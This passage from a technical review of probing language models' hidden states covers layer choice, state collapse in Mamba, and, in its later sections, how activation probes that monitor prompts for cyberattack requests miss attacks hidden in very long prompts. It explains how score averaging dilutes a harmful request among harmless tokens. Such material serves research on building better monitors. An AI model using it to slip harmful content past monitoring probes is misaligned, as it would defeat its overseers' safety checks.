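In all 21 models and on both tests, the probe was most accurate at a layer before the last. In 35 of the 42 cases, the best layer was between one third and two thirds of the way through the model. On documents, probe accuracy fell by an average of 27 points between the best layer and the last in the transformers, and by 14 points in the SSMs.

A likely reason is that the model uses the final layer to predict the next token, which is the beginning of the answer. To copy a value from a list, the model may first need to find the value's position, but it no longer needs the position once it has fetched the value. A later layer can then overwrite the position without harming the answer. This does not always happen, since Llama-3.1-8B still had an accuracy of 99.8% on key-value retrieval at its final layer.

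The choice of layer affects comparisons between architectures. On documents, the transformers lead the SSMs by 25 points at the best layer but only 12 at the final one. The choice also matters for the drop that Hoang and colleagues reported in 2025, which they measured at the final layer. In the revision, Mamba-2.8B's accuracy on key-value retrieval is 70.7% at layer 41 and 47.1% at the final layer, so a final-layer probe misses much of the information available at earlier layers. A study of length would have to report every layer to show whether longer prompts reduce the information available or only make the model discard it sooner.

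The best layer to probe can vary with the input. The models that Lu and colleagues probed needed more layers to locate targets in the middle of the prompt than targets at the beginning. If longer prompts cause a similar delay, a probe at a fixed early layer would lose accuracy even when the model located the target in a later layer.

The delay may also make the answer less accurate. Lu and colleagues extended the document test to prompts with 35 to 50 documents and, for each target position, compared the layer where the probe's accuracy peaked with how often the model answered correctly. Positions with a later peak had less accurate answers. When the model finds the right document late, it may have too few layers left to extract the answer. But some positions might be harder, which would both delay the search and lower answer accuracy.

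Lu and colleagues' results therefore do not establish that the model uses the information their probes detected. The revision has the same limitation because it evaluates the probes rather than the model's answers. Hoang and colleagues propose a useful next step: let a probe at an intermediate layer select the relevant part of the prompt, and test whether the model's answers improve. If they did, the probe would have found something that the model had failed to use.

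Probing accuracy also depends on which tokens the probe reads. For the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, Hoang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using only the last token's. At the final layer of Pythia-2.8B, this lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 76.0% on key-value retrieval and from 45.1% to 28.6% on documents. Information about the answer's position is concentrated in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, and averaging dilutes it. Hoang and colleagues did not report this comparison for SSMs, which might distribute the information differently.

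### Causal tests of recall

To find out which hidden states a model actually uses, researchers can change them and see what happens to the answer. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, did this with small models that they trained on a simple version of key-value retrieval, in which each key and each value is a single token:

```
A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C
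```

The correct next token is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. In the main experiment, each prompt had 32 pairs. Arora and colleagues first replaced the target key in the list with another token, so the model could no longer retrieve the answer. They then copied one hidden state from a run on the original prompt into the run on the altered prompt. If the correct answer became likely again, that hidden state contained the missing information in a form the model could use.

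They restored hidden states at the input to the second layer, in three different places. For the largest models, the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, was:

| Hidden state restored | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| None, original prompt | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| None, altered prompt | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| At the target key | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| At the value after it | 100.0 | 5.4 |
| At the query | 4.3 | 90.3 |

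The transformer's first layer copies each key to the position of the value that follows it, so the hidden state at "3" also encodes that the previous token was C. The second layer then finds the value that has the query's key attached. In Mamba, the first layer completes the whole lookup, so the answer is already present at the query position before the second layer begins.

This difference could easily make probe results misleading. After the first layer, a probe on the value token should be able to tell which key came before it in the transformer, but might fail to do so in Mamba, even though Mamba answers correctly about 90% of the time. Mamba would still have the information, but somewhere other than the value token. Probing the last token, as Hoang and colleagues did, avoids this particular problem because both models eventually move the answer there.

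Before a Mamba layer updates its recurrent state, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Arora and colleagues also found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task reasonably well, the first layer's convolution carried each key to the *next* key in the list. At C in the example above, the convolution has access to both A and 2, so it can combine them before the layer writes them to the state. The recurrent part of the layer then only has to retrieve the pair when the query arrives.

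Mamba failed to learn the retrieval task when it was trained without the convolution, or with one that saw only the current token. With a convolution over just two tokens, it learned the task. The recurrent state was the same size in all these models. Mamba can therefore fail at retrieval even with plenty of memory if it has no good way to connect each key with its value.

This may help explain why pretrained Mamba models struggle with full-length identifiers. Each key and each value in Hoang and colleagues' lists is a string of 32 random characters, which takes up many tokens. A single convolution over four tokens cannot cover a whole key and its value, so the model would have to connect them over several layers or through the recurrent state, and it could do either. In a second task, where related tokens could be far apart, Arora and colleagues found that Mamba learned to retrieve them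 even without convolutions and did so in two steps, much as the transformer does.

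## Recurrent models beyond their training length

A recurrent model can run on an input of any length because it processes each new token by updating its recurrent state once. But during training, the model encounters only the states that arise within its training length. On longer inputs, the state may take values that the model never learned to read or update, even though its size stays the same. This change in the state along the sequence is the clearest candidate for a real instability.

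### State collapse

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Mamba-2 on passkey retrieval, where a model has to repeat a five-digit number hidden in long, repetitive filler. Except for the smallest model, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens and poor or zero beyond 16,000. The models failed even when the number was close to the end of the prompt, so the fading of old tokens can't explain the failure. An earlier version of the paper used the term "state collapse" in its title for this sudden loss of function on long inputs.

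Chen and colleagues argue that the models forget too little. When a layer at position $t$ reads what it wrote at position $m$, its other writes interfere:

$$y_t = T_{t,m}\,x_m + \sum_{j \ne m} T_{t,j}\,x_j$$

The weights $T_{t,j}$ are the same as in the formula for Mamba-2's fading. If old tokens hardly fade, the second term grows with the length of the input and can become much larger than the first, even when the target is recent. In layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens.

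To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues made the model forget more, without any training. In one version, they multiplied the fraction that survives each step by 0.9999 and the strength of each write by 0.75. The first change alone leaves 45% of a token's contribution after 8,000 further tokens and 4% after 32,000. In another version, they subtracted the contribution of all tokens older than the last $r$:

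$$s_t^{(r)} = s_t - \Big(\prod_{u=t-r+1}^{t} a_u\Big)\, s_{t-r}$$

Both versions reduced the rise in the model's prediction loss on long inputs, although the first made predictions on short inputs worse.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model with a built-in way to forget doesn't learn to use it when its state is too large for the training texts. If everything in a text fits in the state, the model can predict well without discarding anything. They trained a Mamba-2 model on 512-token texts and tested it at intervals. As training went on, passkey retrieval improved within 512 tokens and got worse on longer inputs.

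They then measured two lengths for models with different state sizes. The forgetting threshold is the shortest training length at which a model learns to forget, which they judged by whether its loss stayed under control on inputs of a million tokens. The recall length is the longest input on which a model finds the passkey more than 95% of the time. With $N$ the size of the state in millions of numbers and both lengths in thousands of tokens, they fitted

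$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N - 4.469, \qquad T_{\text{recall}} = 4.756\,(1.365^{N} - 1) - 0.742$$

For the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has nearly 13 million numbers, the formulas give about 62,000 and 258,000 tokens. The fits are very close, but they are based on at most six model sizes.

The recall length describes how long a model can retain a five-digit number, which takes 17 bits, through repetitive filler. The forgetting threshold describes what a model learns from training texts of a given length. Neither measures how many bits the state can hold. The threshold also implies that enlarging the state without lengthening the training texts makes the failure more likely.

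When Chen and colleagues gave the model a prompt of nothing but line breaks, the mean and variance of the state in some heads changed sharply once the prompt passed the training length. This fits poorly with their description of the problem as an overloaded memory, because a prompt with almost no information cannot have filled the state's capacity. A layer that keeps nearly everything it writes will build up large values even when the writes contain nothing new.

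### Unexplored states

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the unexplored states hypothesis: recurrent models can fail beyond their training length because they reach states they did not encounter in training, even if those states are not overloaded. A recurrent model computes each output from the current token and the current state, $y_t = f(x_t, s_t)$. Training starts every text from a state of zeros and stops after $T$ tokens, so the model learns $f$ only for the states it reaches in between. If later states follow a different distribution, $f$ may not work on them.

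In the official Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, where the model's training texts ended. The increase came from a few heads, while most of the others stayed steady.

The hypothesis also accounts for the role of training. Models trained on longer texts did better on inputs beyond their training length, and larger models needed longer training texts. More training made the problem worse, as Chen and colleagues also found. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token texts began to fail on longer inputs only after processing at least 7.5 times as much text as the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard guide to training budgets, recommend for its size. According to the hypothesis, the model gradually overfits to the states that occur early in a text.

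To measure how much early tokens affect a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare the model's output on the full input with its output after they remove the first $t$ tokens. They call the difference Effective Remembrance:

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w} \big|\, q(w \mid x_{0:T}) - q(w \mid x_{t:T}) \,\big|$$

Here $q(w \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the next token is $w$. If removing the first 100 tokens lowers the probability of one token from 70% to 40% and raises that of another by the same amount, Effective Remembrance at $t = 100$ is 0.3. A value of 0 means that the removed tokens made no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

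On inputs of 8,192 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 had high Effective Remembrance even when $t$ was small, meaning that its predictions depended heavily on the beginning of the input. In ordinary text, a few tokens from thousands of positions back should hardly matter. Exponential decay allows this dependence on early tokens if the decay is slow enough in some heads.

Effective Remembrance can be high both for a model that correctly recalls a fact from the first page and for one whose predictions the first page disrupts, so it doesn't measure useful memory. For small $t$, even the shortened input is about four times the training length, so both predictions come from unfamiliar states. Part of the difference between them may come from how erratically the model behaves in those states.

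### Retraining with the same state

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, a model should improve once training includes them, even if the training texts stay short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by starting texts from a nonzero state $s_{-1}$. The state at position $t$ then contains an extra term:

$$s_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t}\Big(\prod_{u=j+1}^{t}\bar{A}_u\Big)\bar{B}_j x_j + \Big(\prod_{u=0}^{t}\bar{A}_u\Big) s_{-1}$$

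They compared four sources for the starting state, training the official Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps with each. They measured perplexity, a standard score for next-token prediction in which lower is better, at every position up to 32,000 tokens.

| Method | Starting state | Effect on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Random numbers with one fixed variance | Slight gain at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
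| Fitted noise | Random numbers with the mean and variance of each head's real final states | Large gain at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| State Passing | The final state from an unrelated text | Success at all three sizes |
| Truncated backpropagation through time | The final state from the previous chunk of the same text | Success at all three sizes |

The method worked better when the starting states were closer to real ones. State Passing did about as well as training on consecutive chunks of a long text, even though its starting state came from a different text. Training therefore had to include the kinds of states that long texts produce, but not the long texts themselves.

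At half a million tokens per step, 100 steps of additional training use 50 million tokens, about 0.02% of the original training. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, Mamba-2 models first trained on 2,048-token texts could process up to 128,000 tokens without a sharp rise in perplexity. The original Mamba took 1,000 steps.

With State Passing, the state's standard deviation no longer rose much after 2,048 tokens. The state as a whole was larger than without it at almost every position, so large values in themselves were not the problem.

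The size of the state was exactly the same before and after retraining, so size did not cause this failure. One could object that low perplexity is a weak test. A model could achieve it by ignoring everything except the last 2,048 tokens, and Effective Remembrance of distant tokens did fall after State Passing. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu answered this with tasks that require distant information:

- On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for a question through a long text, State Passing improved the 780-million-parameter model, which performed reasonably up to 256,000 tokens.
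- On passkey retrieval, fine-tuning the same model with fitted noise gave perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens. Models fine-tuned with noise could handle inputs at least twice as long as models with ordinary fine-tuning.
- A small model that learned to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of the characters right on strings of 300, and 47% with State Passing.

Copying was still far from solved, so unfamiliar states are not the only obstacle to remembering long inputs. We also can't tell from these experiments whether the original models had lost the answer or still held it in a state they could no longer read, because retraining changes both how a model updates its state and how it reads it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured outputs and the statistics of the state but did not train probes.

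Training on a wider range of states may also have a drawback. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) tested how well Mamba reconstructs images from sequences of different lengths and found a trade-off in performance across lengths. Mamba adapted to the lengths in its training data instead of learning a method that works at any length. The study did not use probe classifiers.

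### Changing the decay or skipping tokens

Other researchers have changed what the state retains. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), Peihao Wang and colleagues proved the exponential decay and proposed a remedy called polarization. It fixes the surviving fraction at 1 for one coordinate of the state, so that it never fades, and at 0 for another, so that it contains only the current token. In *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, Das and Zhu explain that without such constraints, the learned fractions fall into a narrow range and the model lacks a mix of short and long memory.

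Polarization improved recall in Mamba models trained on lists of key-value pairs. Adding layers to the standard model could even lower its accuracy, but a deeper model did better when the coordinate was fixed at 0. Since the state had the same number of coordinates, the gain came from how the model used them. The tests scored only the models' answers. A coordinate that never fades could also hurt performance on inputs beyond the training length, because it keeps accumulating writes, which Chen and colleagues blame for state collapse. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) likewise traces the problem to the transition matrix $A$, which helps set the decay, and adjusts it to improve performance on longer inputs.

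Token filtering keeps the decay rates but skips some of the updates. Mamba computes a step size $\Delta_t$ for each token, which controls how much of the state fades and how much the token writes to it. When $\Delta_t$ is zero, nothing fades and nothing is written, so the state stays the same. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested this in *DeciMamba* (2024) on passkey retrieval, using small models trained on 2,000-token inputs. Without filtering, Mamba-130M had perfect accuracy up to 8,000 tokens, 80% at 16,000 and zero at 32,000. With filtering, it had perfect accuracy at 128,000. Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, failed at 4,000.

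*LongMamba* (2025) divides the channels of each layer into local ones, whose memory is much shorter than the training length, and global ones, whose memory spans it. It filters tokens only in the global channels. *LAMB* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this division but selects tokens differently. It calculates how strongly each earlier token influences the last 32 tokens of the prompt and keeps the most influential ones. On RULER with 16,000 tokens, Mamba2-1.3B averaged 0.27% without filtering, 10.82% with LongMamba and 33.96% with LAMB. Neither method requires retraining or a larger state.

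These results also cover only the models' outputs, and several explanations fit them. Ye and colleagues attribute the original failure to too much fading, while Chen and colleagues attribute it to too little. When tokens are skipped, the state shrinks fewer times and accumulates fewer writes. The number of updates also stays closer to the number seen in training, which should help if the unexplored states hypothesis is correct.

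LAMB has another advantage over a plain recurrent model. The last 32 tokens normally include the question, so LAMB can use it to decide which earlier tokens enter the state, in effect searching the prompt. Its success therefore doesn't show that the unfiltered state contained the answer. With this help, Mamba2-1.3B scored 99% on the easiest single-fact test, but only 40%, 6% and 0% on the three tests with several competing keys.

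Restoring normal perplexity is not enough to restore memory. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026), Mamba-2's perplexity rose from 13.18 at 2,000 tokens to 265.6 at 4,000, while LongMamba's was 14.68 at 4,000. A variant that suppressed the decay had a still lower perplexity of 14.27. But on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, the variant scored 9.57, against 13.73 for LongMamba and 7.1 for plain Mamba-2. The paper calls this variant "Probe", but it is a modified model, not a probing classifier.

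### Gates and steering

Among studies of these interventions, only *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) probes the recurrent state itself. The researchers asked two large Mamba-2 models to find the phone number for a given name in a list, and put the name before the list. The models could therefore ignore every other entry and needed to store only one number, but accuracy still fell as the list grew. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

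To find out what the recurrent state contained, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on the state after the target entry. The probes could read the correct profession more easily, and at earlier layers, when the entry had the mark. Without the mark, the state contained less readable information about the profession, although it had plenty of room for it.

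The difference came from the step size $\Delta_t$, which Yarden and colleagues call the selection gate. When they ran the model on an unmarked list but substituted the gate values from the marked version only at the ten digits of the target number, accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked list. The reverse substitution lowered accuracy on marked lists by a similar amount. Enlarging the gates at those ten digits made accuracy nearly perfect. This shows that the state could hold the number and that later layers could retrieve it, though it isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing where the answer is.

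The gates were wrong because the information they needed became available too late in the network. Linear probes could tell a marked target entry from the others within one or two layers, but took nearly ten layers to reach their best accuracy when the target was unmarked. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference, and by then the input had already passed through many of the layers that matter most for storing the number. This loss of information comes from what the model learned and doesn't depend on the input being longer than the training texts.

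Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, also improved models without enlarging the state. In layer 20 of the 24 layers in Mamba-130M, they multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5. They chose activations that varied strongly with $\Delta$ and whose removal affected next-token prediction. They also trained a new model, Stable-Mamba, with several changes to the architecture:

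| Test | Mamba | Steered Mamba | Stable-Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a long text | 84.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Question answering | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Pathfinder, a long-sequence benchmark | 60.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% |

Steering raised performance by 8.27% on average across seven SSMs and six benchmarks. These scores measure outputs and do not isolate inputs beyond the training length. The gain still suggests that the original models did not make full use of their memory, because steering changed neither the weights nor the state size.

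The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weaker. The method selected 668 of the layer's 768 candidates. Sunku Mohan and colleagues identify the bottleneck by a spike in entropy, but in their conference slides, low entropy is the sign of a bottleneck. Stable-Mamba is even harder to interpret. It adds only 256 parameters, but it combines memory at several timescales, a form of sparse attention, new gates and changes to training, so its gains can't be attributed to any one of them.

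### Failures that need only a few bits

Some tasks require so little memory that a model can't run short of it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on three such tasks, using sequences of 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of up to 120. In the parity task, the model says after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the model tracks which of six orders they are in. In the bracket task, the model tracks how many brackets are open, up to ten.

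| Task | Memory needed | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 bit | 100.0% | 77.3% | 66.6% |
| Permutations | 2.6 bits | 100.0% | 48.2% | 42.1% |
| Open brackets | 3.5 bits | 61.6% | 52.4% | 37.4% |

The percentages are accuracy at 120 symbols. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, solved the first two tasks at three times its training length. Mamba did not, even though one bit is a negligible part of its state. If the scores average over all 120 positions, a model would get the transformer's 66.6% on parity by answering the first 40 correctly and guessing the rest. By the same calculation, Mamba was right about 66% of the time after position 40.

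Jiang also intervened at the longer lengths. After training a linear probe on sequences of 40 symbols, Jiang took the direction $\hat{w}$ that the probe used and removed it from the hidden states on longer sequences:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

For parity and permutations, accuracy fell by less than 5% at every length and in every architecture, so the models may not have used the information the probe decoded.

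But the hidden states evidently encoded the same information along other directions too, because a new probe trained on the altered states recovered the original accuracy. On parity, a Mamba probe scored 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it. Jiang then removed one direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until a linear probe could read little or nothing or the removals reached the limit of 100 directions. Removing all these directions reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

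The small effects on long sequences therefore don't show that the models had stopped using the encoding they learned on short ones. These effects were also measured as changes in task accuracy, so they don't establish whether the original probe is still accurate at 120 symbols.

### The 4,000-token prompts in the 2025 experiment

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give a training length of 2,048 tokens for the official Mamba and Mamba-2 models. The longest prompts in Hoang and colleagues' 2025 experiment were nearly twice that length. Chen and colleagues give 8,000 tokens for Mamba-2, but the lower figure is more credible because Gu helped create both architectures.

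The harm from exceeding the training length may depend on the model. *DeciMamba* reports that the perplexity of the original Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters barely changed between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, rising from 10.31 to 10.5. Over the same range, Mamba-2's perplexity rose twentyfold. This difference could help explain why Mamba2-2.7B did better than Mamba-2.8B on lists of 35 pairs but worse on key-value retrieval at 4,000 tokens. A larger state helps within the training length, but a model needs longer training texts to learn to manage it.

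Smoothness and stability scores stayed nearly flat at 4,000 tokens, but they do not rule out unfamiliar recurrent states. These scores measure hidden states across depth, whereas the shift occurs in the recurrent state along the sequence, and only in a few heads. Mamba-2 also rescales what it reads from the recurrent state before passing it on, so the recurrent state could double in size without making the hidden state any larger.

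Unfamiliar states can't explain the whole drop in the 2025 experiment, because transformers also lost accuracy within their training length. Researchers could test the effect of unfamiliar states in the Mamba models directly by retraining Mamba-2.8B and Mamba2-2.7B with State Passing for a few hundred steps, then training new probes on the same 4,000-token prompts. Retraining wouldn't change how much memory the models have, so added capacity couldn't explain any recovery in accuracy.

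## Probes trained on short inputs and used on long ones

A researcher can test long inputs with a probe trained on long inputs or with one trained on short inputs. The two methods can give opposite results on the same hidden states. This matters in practice because companies that use probes to monitor users' prompts often train the probes on short prompts, which cost far less to process.

### Old and new probes

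Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. In short prompts, the first coordinate is 1 if the target is in the first half of the list and −1 if it is in the second half. The second coordinate is 0.5 or −0.5 at random. In long prompts, the model produces the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees:

| Prompt | Target in first half | Target in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Short | (1, ±0.5) | (−1, ±0.5) |
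| Long | (±0.5, 1) | (±0.5, −1) |

A probe trained on the short prompts uses the sign of the first coordinate. In the long prompts that sign is random, so the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A new probe trained on the long prompts uses the second coordinate and has 100% accuracy.

The same holds for any consistent linear change that can be undone. If long prompts turn each hidden state $h$ into $Rh + c$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a fixed vector, a new probe with the weights

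$$W' = WR^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - WR^{-1}c$$

gives the long prompts exactly the scores that the old probe gave the short ones. A retrained probe therefore cannot detect such a change, however large it is, but an old probe can.

Training one probe on both lengths sometimes avoids the problem. In the example, a probe that adds the two coordinates gets the right sign in every case. If the rotation were 180 degrees, no probe could work at both lengths unless it also received the prompt length as an input, because the same vector would mean "first half" in a short prompt and "second half" in a long one.

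If only $c$ changes, every score from a two-label probe shifts by the same amount, so a new threshold restores the old accuracy without retraining.

A probe trained on short inputs can also fail on long ones when the encoding has not changed. Suppose a model always encodes the target's position in a list of pairs. On lists of 10 pairs, a probe learns that positions above 5 belong to the second half. On a list of 50 pairs, it wrongly puts positions 6 to 25 in the second half, and its accuracy drops to 60%. To avoid this, tests on longer prompts should add filler and keep the same pairs and labels.

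### The procedure in the 2025 experiment

Hoang and colleagues almost certainly trained new probes for each prompt length. They do not say so directly, but the number of labels grew with the prompt, and a probe trained on prompts with five pairs has no output for a sixth. They do not report testing any probe on prompts longer than those it was trained on.

A consistent rotation or shift can't explain the drop in accuracy, since the new probes would have adapted to it. This is stronger evidence against that kind of instability than the flat smoothness scores, which didn't compare hidden states between lengths. Accuracy could still have fallen because the encoding varies more among long prompts than among short ones, or because it is no longer linear.

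The argument assumes that the new probes had enough training. Hoang and colleagues trained them on 20,000 examples for 150 passes, updating the weights once per pass. That may be too few updates to reach the best weights, particularly when there are more labels to learn. Training until the loss stopped falling would test this assumption.

### Combining scores from many tokens

The retrieval probes read only the last token, but a probe for harmful requests usually scores every token and pools the scores into a single number for the prompt. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which tested probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, treats pooling as part of the probe's design. Pooling can fail on long prompts even when the hidden states are as readable as they are on short ones.

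The simplest way to find a short harmful passage is to take the highest token score. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of $n$ tokens triggers the probe with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, this probability is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 63% for 100,000, and more than 99.9% for 900,000. Neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores, so they are not independent, and the actual increase should be slower.

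Averaging has the opposite problem, because harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags prompts with an average above zero. A 100-token prompt containing the request averages 4.5. Beyond 550 tokens the average is negative, and at 900,000 it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, even though the scores of the 50 tokens haven't changed.

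An attention probe instead takes a weighted average, using weights it learns to compute from the hidden states. Extra tokens still dilute the signal, as they do in a transformer's own attention. If each of the 50 harmful tokens scores 5 points higher than every other token before the softmax, the 50 together get 89% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.8% in one of 900,000.

A compromise is to average the scores in a short sliding window and take the highest average. Suppose harmless token scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and tokens in a ten-token harmful phrase score 3 higher on average. Among 100,000 harmless tokens, the highest score is typically about 4.4, and the highest in the phrase is about 4.5, so the maximum token score barely separates them. With ten-token windows, the phrase averages 3, while the highest harmless average is at most about 1.4.

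### Google DeepMind's tests on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these designs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from harmless prompts, using hidden states from the middle layer. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

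The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make them, the researchers took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini recall related GitHub repositories and put the code before or after each request. They made the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They compared several ways of pooling:

- The mean probe averages a linear score over all tokens.
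- The moving-average probe keeps the mean probe's training method, but then takes the highest value of a running average. The latest token counts for half of this average, the one before for a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens make up 94% of it.
- The attention probe first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then takes weighted averages with ten sets of learned weights, called heads.
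- MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with its highest token value and adds up the results.
- The rolling attention probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

They also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. The best design resembled MultiMax but took both the lowest and the highest value of each feature.

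For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting points. They picked the best one, and its threshold, using short prompts only. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each probe missed and of harmless prompts that it flagged:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
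| Mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained as attention, used as MultiMax | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| Trained and used as MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.76 |
| Rolling attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74 | 4.76 | 0.1 | 1.72 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |

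The probes that used averages missed nearly all the long attacks, while those that used maximums caught them but raised more false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts, although they describe it as triggering too often on long prompts.

The moving-average probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.01% on short prompts to 13.55% on long ones, which is a smaller rise than if each token triggered false alarms independently. About 14 independent short prompts would have the same 13.55% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and the long prompts were surely much more than 14 times as long.

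Switching the attention probe to MultiMax pooling after training hurt its performance. During training, a token with a misleadingly high value does little harm if its attention weight is low. MultiMax ignores the weights, so such a token can cause a false alarm. Training with MultiMax from the start cut false alarms from 44% to 8%, although a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. MultiMax results varied greatly between training runs.

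Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. When they resampled their training runs, the rolling probe beat the attention probe and both linear probes more than 99% of the time, but was no better than AlphaEvolve's design. The ranking of the best probes is also uncertain because the test set may have been small. The percentages of missed long attacks fit a set of only 231 prompts, although the appendices mention sets of 1,718 and 436. On 231 prompts, the gap between 3.03% and 4.76% is four attacks.

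Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because hidden states for up to a million tokens per prompt do not fit in the processors' memory. The resulting probe's percentages do not work out to whole numbers of prompts for the test set sizes that fit the table's other rows, so the researchers probably tested it on different prompts. AlphaEvolve's design was trained on short prompts, but the search that produced it used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep.

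The probes did worse on conversations where the harmful intent emerges over several turns. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of these attacks and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. The moving-average probe missed 5% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations.

These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The paper also recommends a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. A cascade can't correct every pooling failure, because the probe may classify a diluted attack as clearly harmless and not pass it on.

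### Moved encodings or poor pooling

The clearest evidence against the idea that the encoding moves in long inputs comes from the long attacks that begin with the harmful request. Because the model reads from left to right, the request's hidden states are the same whether 100 or 900,000 tokens follow. If the test set contains 231 attacks, the mean probe missed 229 of them, so it must have missed nearly all of those that begin with the request. These misses therefore come from the tokens after the request and from how the probe averages them.

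When the request comes at the end of a long prompt, its hidden states could differ from those in short prompts. The mean and moving-average probes both learn their linear weights from averaged scores on short prompts, but the moving-average probe caught 98% of long attacks and flagged 14% of long harmless prompts. If the encoding had rotated by 90 degrees, the old weights would have produced noise, and the probe would have flagged attacks and harmless prompts about equally often. Much of the information must still have been readable in the old direction.

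The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Kramár and colleagues chose the training run and the threshold separately for each design. The repositories may also have helped, since a probe could have reacted to the code if Gemini recalled hacking tools to go with the harmful requests. The linear probes may also be weaker than necessary, because the training settings suited larger probes. On a set of public benchmarks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work.

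The original attention probe did slightly better than its MultiMax and rolling versions on those benchmarks, where the training and test data were alike. The advantage of these two versions on long prompts therefore seems to come from the change in length between training and use, as the pooling explanation predicts.

Training on long prompts works, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct. An attention probe could have learned a new direction for the harmful content, or learned to score harmful tokens further above the others so that the softmax diluted them less. Kramár and colleagues take the result as proof that attention probes have enough capacity for long inputs, but that conclusion is compatible with both possibilities.

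The rise in false alarms could likewise come from having more tokens, from unusual code in the repositories, or from a shift that raises every score on long prompts. Error rates at a single threshold also depend on how the researchers weigh missed attacks against false alarms. When they gave missed attacks a fifth of the original weight, the rolling attention probe's miss rate on long attacks rose from 3% to 10% and its false alarm rate fell from 1.2% to 0.4%.

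Classifiers that don't use probes can also fail on long prompts. When asked to classify the prompts directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 6%.

A cleaner test would apply the same trained probe to a request in a short prompt and to the same request after a long stretch of code, then compare the scores token by token. If the scores stayed the same, any failure would be due to pooling. If they fell, training a new probe on those tokens in long prompts would show whether the information was still readable in another direction.

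### Reading only the end of a conversation

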